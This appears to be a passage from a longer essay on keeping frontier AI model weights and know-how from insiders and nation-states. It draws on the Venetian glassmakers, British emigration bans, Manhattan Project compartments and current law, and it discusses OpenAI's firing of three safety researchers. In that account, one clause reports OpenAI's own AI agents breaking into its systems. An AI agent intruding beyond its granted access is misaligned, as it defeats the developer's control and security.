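On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's security scale for model weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below level 3. The difference matters because protection against insiders begins at level 3. If the rating is right, neither company could reliably keep its weights from a capable state.

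In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Harjas argues that American companies should not advance the frontier until they can keep states out. The break-in shows that an outsider can sometimes use an insider's access without recruiting the insider, but it doesn't show that the intruders could have taken the model weights.

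Companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie security to how dangerous a model is, have only partly dealt with insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic promised controls against employees who had no access to the systems that process its weights, but the standard it was then adopting excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's level 2, which doesn't cover insiders, for several dangerous capabilities, and reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Both documents left out the insiders best placed to steal the weights, but companies revise these frameworks often, so neither is a reliable guide to current practice.

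### Venice and its glassmakers

Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291, officially because of the fire risk. Having the workshops on one island also made them easier to supervise. The republic forbade its glassmakers to practise their trade abroad, under threat of penalties, but it also treated them well. A nobleman could marry a Murano glassmaker's daughter, for instance, without costing his children their rank.

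Glassmakers left Venice anyway. By the middle of the sixteenth century craftsmen in Antwerp were making glass in the Venetian style, and in 1575 Elizabeth I granted Giacomo Verzelini, a Venetian, the sole right to make it in England. Venice also had no control over Altare, a town near Genoa whose glassmakers made a business of working abroad and teaching what they knew.

Mirror-making was a better-kept secret. Murano dominated the European trade in fine mirrors for about a century and a half, until Louis XIV's minister Colbert lured some of its workers to Paris in 1665. They were reluctant to let French colleagues learn the craft. Two died in early 1667, which started rumours of Venetian poison that nobody has proved, and most of the others soon went home. The French carried on with their own glassmakers, and before the end of the century they were casting larger sheets than Murano's glassblowers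 could make.

It's hard to say how much of that century and a half Venice owed to its laws. Mirror-making was difficult, and Murano had trained workers, good materials and a reputation, which would have given its monopoly some protection even without threats. The monopoly ended partly because a rival found a better method, which laws against emigration can't prevent.

### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

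In 1719 Britain made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign countries, after French agents had hired watchmakers and metalworkers. An artisan abroad who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose the right to own or inherit property in Britain. Parliament later raised the penalties and banned the export of many kinds of machinery. It repealed the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824 and the last restrictions on machinery exports in 1843.

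Samuel Slater's emigration shows the ban's weakness. He had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1789 he sailed for America without telling anyone his trade. He took no drawings, so officials had nothing to find. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought spinning machines that nobody could get to work properly. With the help of local craftsmen, Slater had a working mill by the end of 1790. Like the smiths of Tanegashima, Brown had the artefact but succeeded only when the specialist arrived.

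Slater was one of many. In *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), the economic historian David Landes puts the number of skilled British workers on the Continent by 1825 at 2,000 or more. The ban didn't stop people leaving, though nobody knows how many more would have gone without it.

Yet foreign industry was often slow to catch up. In *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998), John Harris found that the French state recruited British workers throughout the eighteenth century to acquire British methods, but still struggled with processes that used coal. British workers had learned over generations how coal behaved in a furnace, and a few emigrants could not pass on all of that knowledge. If Harris is right, Britain's lead lasted mainly because the skill was hard to transfer, and the law contributed little.

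### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Groves wanted people on the bomb project to know only what their jobs required. Tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped produce enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to relax the rule and held a regular colloquium where scientists discussed one another's problems.

The worst leaks came from Los Alamos. Fuchs and Hall both worked there, and Fuchs knew far more about the design than he could have learned inside a single compartment. This is only limited evidence for Groves's rule, because Los Alamos had the secrets most worth stealing and spies would have concentrated on it anyway. Compartments elsewhere also had gaps. The spy George Koval's job measuring radiation at Oak Ridge took him into buildings that most workers never saw. Today's systems administrators and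 security staff similarly have to cross boundaries that confine everyone else.

Secrecy also slowed the work. The physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young soldiers who operated calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began inventing better methods and solved nine in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and some of the ninefold speed-up would have come with practice. But a company that hides the purpose of the work should expect fewer ideas from its staff.

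Feynman also said that workers at Oak Ridge didn't know the uranium solutions they were handling could start a chain reaction if they stored too much in one place. The army had kept this from them because it was secret. Los Alamos had to insist that the workers be told, because they couldn't run the plant safely without knowing.

### Paying people to stay

In the chronicles, the garrison that refused to ransom Bousas and the emperor who cut his engineer's pay before the attack on Mesembria both look foolish. Chroniclers liked that moral, but post-Soviet Russia offers better evidence that supporting specialists helps keep them from working for rivals. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research at home. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists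 and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, but those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to consider it.

The survey measured what people were willing to tell an interviewer, and scientists who win grants may differ from those who don't. Still, its results fit Carrigan's finding that the feared exodus never happened. The grants were also cheap compared with almost any other way of keeping weapons from spreading.

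AI researchers, by contrast, already earn a lot, and a rich rival can always offer more, as Meta did in 2025. Money is more likely to help with the less well-known staff who look after the machines and the accounts, because they don't get offers of $100 million.

### Today's laws

American trade-secret law protects information but not skill. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not bar someone from taking a job, and may restrict what they do there only on evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret. Knowing the secret is not enough. The law is more useful against a person like Ding, who uploaded documents, than against one who remembers which experiments failed. It works best between companies under the jurisdiction of the same courts.

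A *non-compete agreement* goes further by forbidding someone to join a competitor for a time. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. Michigan also had a ban but repealed it in 1985, apparently by accident, which created a natural experiment. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors there with those in other states that didn't enforce such agreements, and found that job moves fell by about 8 per cent, and by more among people with specialised skills. If California began enforcing non-competes, most of the ideas that now move between AI companies would probably still do so, but more slowly.

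Vetting examines a person's past before they get access. Fuchs passed it even though British officials knew of a report that he was a communist. They gave the report little weight, and the Americans accepted Britain's word for him. Vetting also can't predict what someone will want three years later.

Export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in its own office, the law can count that as an export to the person's country. In January 2025 the American government introduced a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

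China has tried something closer to Venice's approach. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been unable to travel freely because the company held their passports. Such restrictions make it harder for foreign spies to approach researchers at conferences, but they also keep the researchers from learning about other attendees' work. No public evidence shows whether the restrictions have prevented any leaks.

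### Suspicion by nationality

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain insights to people cleared by one country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. This would be a drastic step for an American AI company. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Many have since become American citizens or could do so, but the figure is a rough guide to how many people a strict rule might affect.

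The Manhattan Project could not have worked under a ban on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A ban would have kept out the Soviet spy Fuchs, who was German by birth and British by naturalisation, but it would not have kept out Hall, another Soviet spy, who was born in New York.

Suspicion can also produce the loss it is meant to prevent. Qian Xuesen had helped to found a leading American rocket laboratory, and he applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year, officials accused him of communist ties and took away his security clearance. They kept him in the country under restrictions for five years, by the end of which much of what he knew was out of date, and then let him go to China, where he worked on missiles.

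More recently, the US Department of Justice's China Initiative (2018–2022) prosecuted a number of academics, several of them unsuccessfully. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that around six in ten had thought about leaving the country. Far fewer may actually leave, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But a policy that makes even a few hundred good researchers leave could move more know-how to China than a handful of spies would.

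### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Secrecy rules can also discourage staff from warning outsiders about danger. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which it confirmed on 9 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a warning. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had done.

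The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company said it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that how OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

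Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing the job the company gave them. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules said. Either way, the remaining staff have learned that talking to an approved evaluator can end a career. They don't know which disclosures are forbidden, so some will say less than the rules allow.

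The law gives staff limited protection when they speak to outside evaluators. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator such as METR is neither, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, but mainly so that staff can report security problems. A company could reduce the conflict between secrecy and disclosure by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its staff may tell the evaluator, and by letting someone outside the management chain settle doubtful cases. This would also protect secrets, because staff who know what they may share are less likely to reveal something they shouldn't.

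Dismissal is also a poor way to keep a secret, because the three former employees know just as much as before and have less reason to be loyal.

### Matching the measure to the secret

Much of the burden of secrecy comes from applying the same rules to everything. Model weights, documents and skills leak in different ways, and a measure that protects one well may do nothing for another.

| Measure | Weight file | Code and documents | Skill and memory |
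|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets people use but not copy | Strong | Weak, since staff must read them | None |
| Cap on outgoing data | Potentially strong, though experts disagree | Almost none | None |
| Compartments | Useful | Strong | Limits what each person learns |
| Trade-secret law | Too late once copies spread | Useful between companies under the same courts | Weak |
| Non-competes and travel bans | None | Little | Some delay |
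| Good pay and fair treatment | Some | Some | Probably the best available |

These ratings are judgements, and only a few are backed by any measurements, but they suggest beginning with the weights. Most of the strong measures for weights act on machines, so a company can adopt them without asking employees about their travel or relationships. They are also the most urgent, because nobody can recall a leaked file. Since 2024 RAND has recommended that companies keep weights only on a limited number of monitored servers, a rule that has no equivalent for ideas.

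For documents, the lighter forms of compartmentalisation seem worthwhile. Ding could open so many because Google shared them so widely, and a rule that made him ask for each set would have caused his colleagues little inconvenience. The case for levels 4 and 5 is much weaker unless a company holds an insight that a state would spend years trying to get and couldn't soon work out for itself.

Protective measures may at most delay the spread of skill. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain to stay away from competitors for up to a year. At the rate of progress from 2012 to 2023, a technique that doubles efficiency is worth about eight months' advance, so during a year's leave a rival would, on average, gain at least as much by other means. The rival might still benefit from adding the old technique to its own, but the former employee's secrets would be a year old.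 After a year on pay, the employee would also have no particular reason to feel the resentment that Bousas felt outside the walls of Appiaria.
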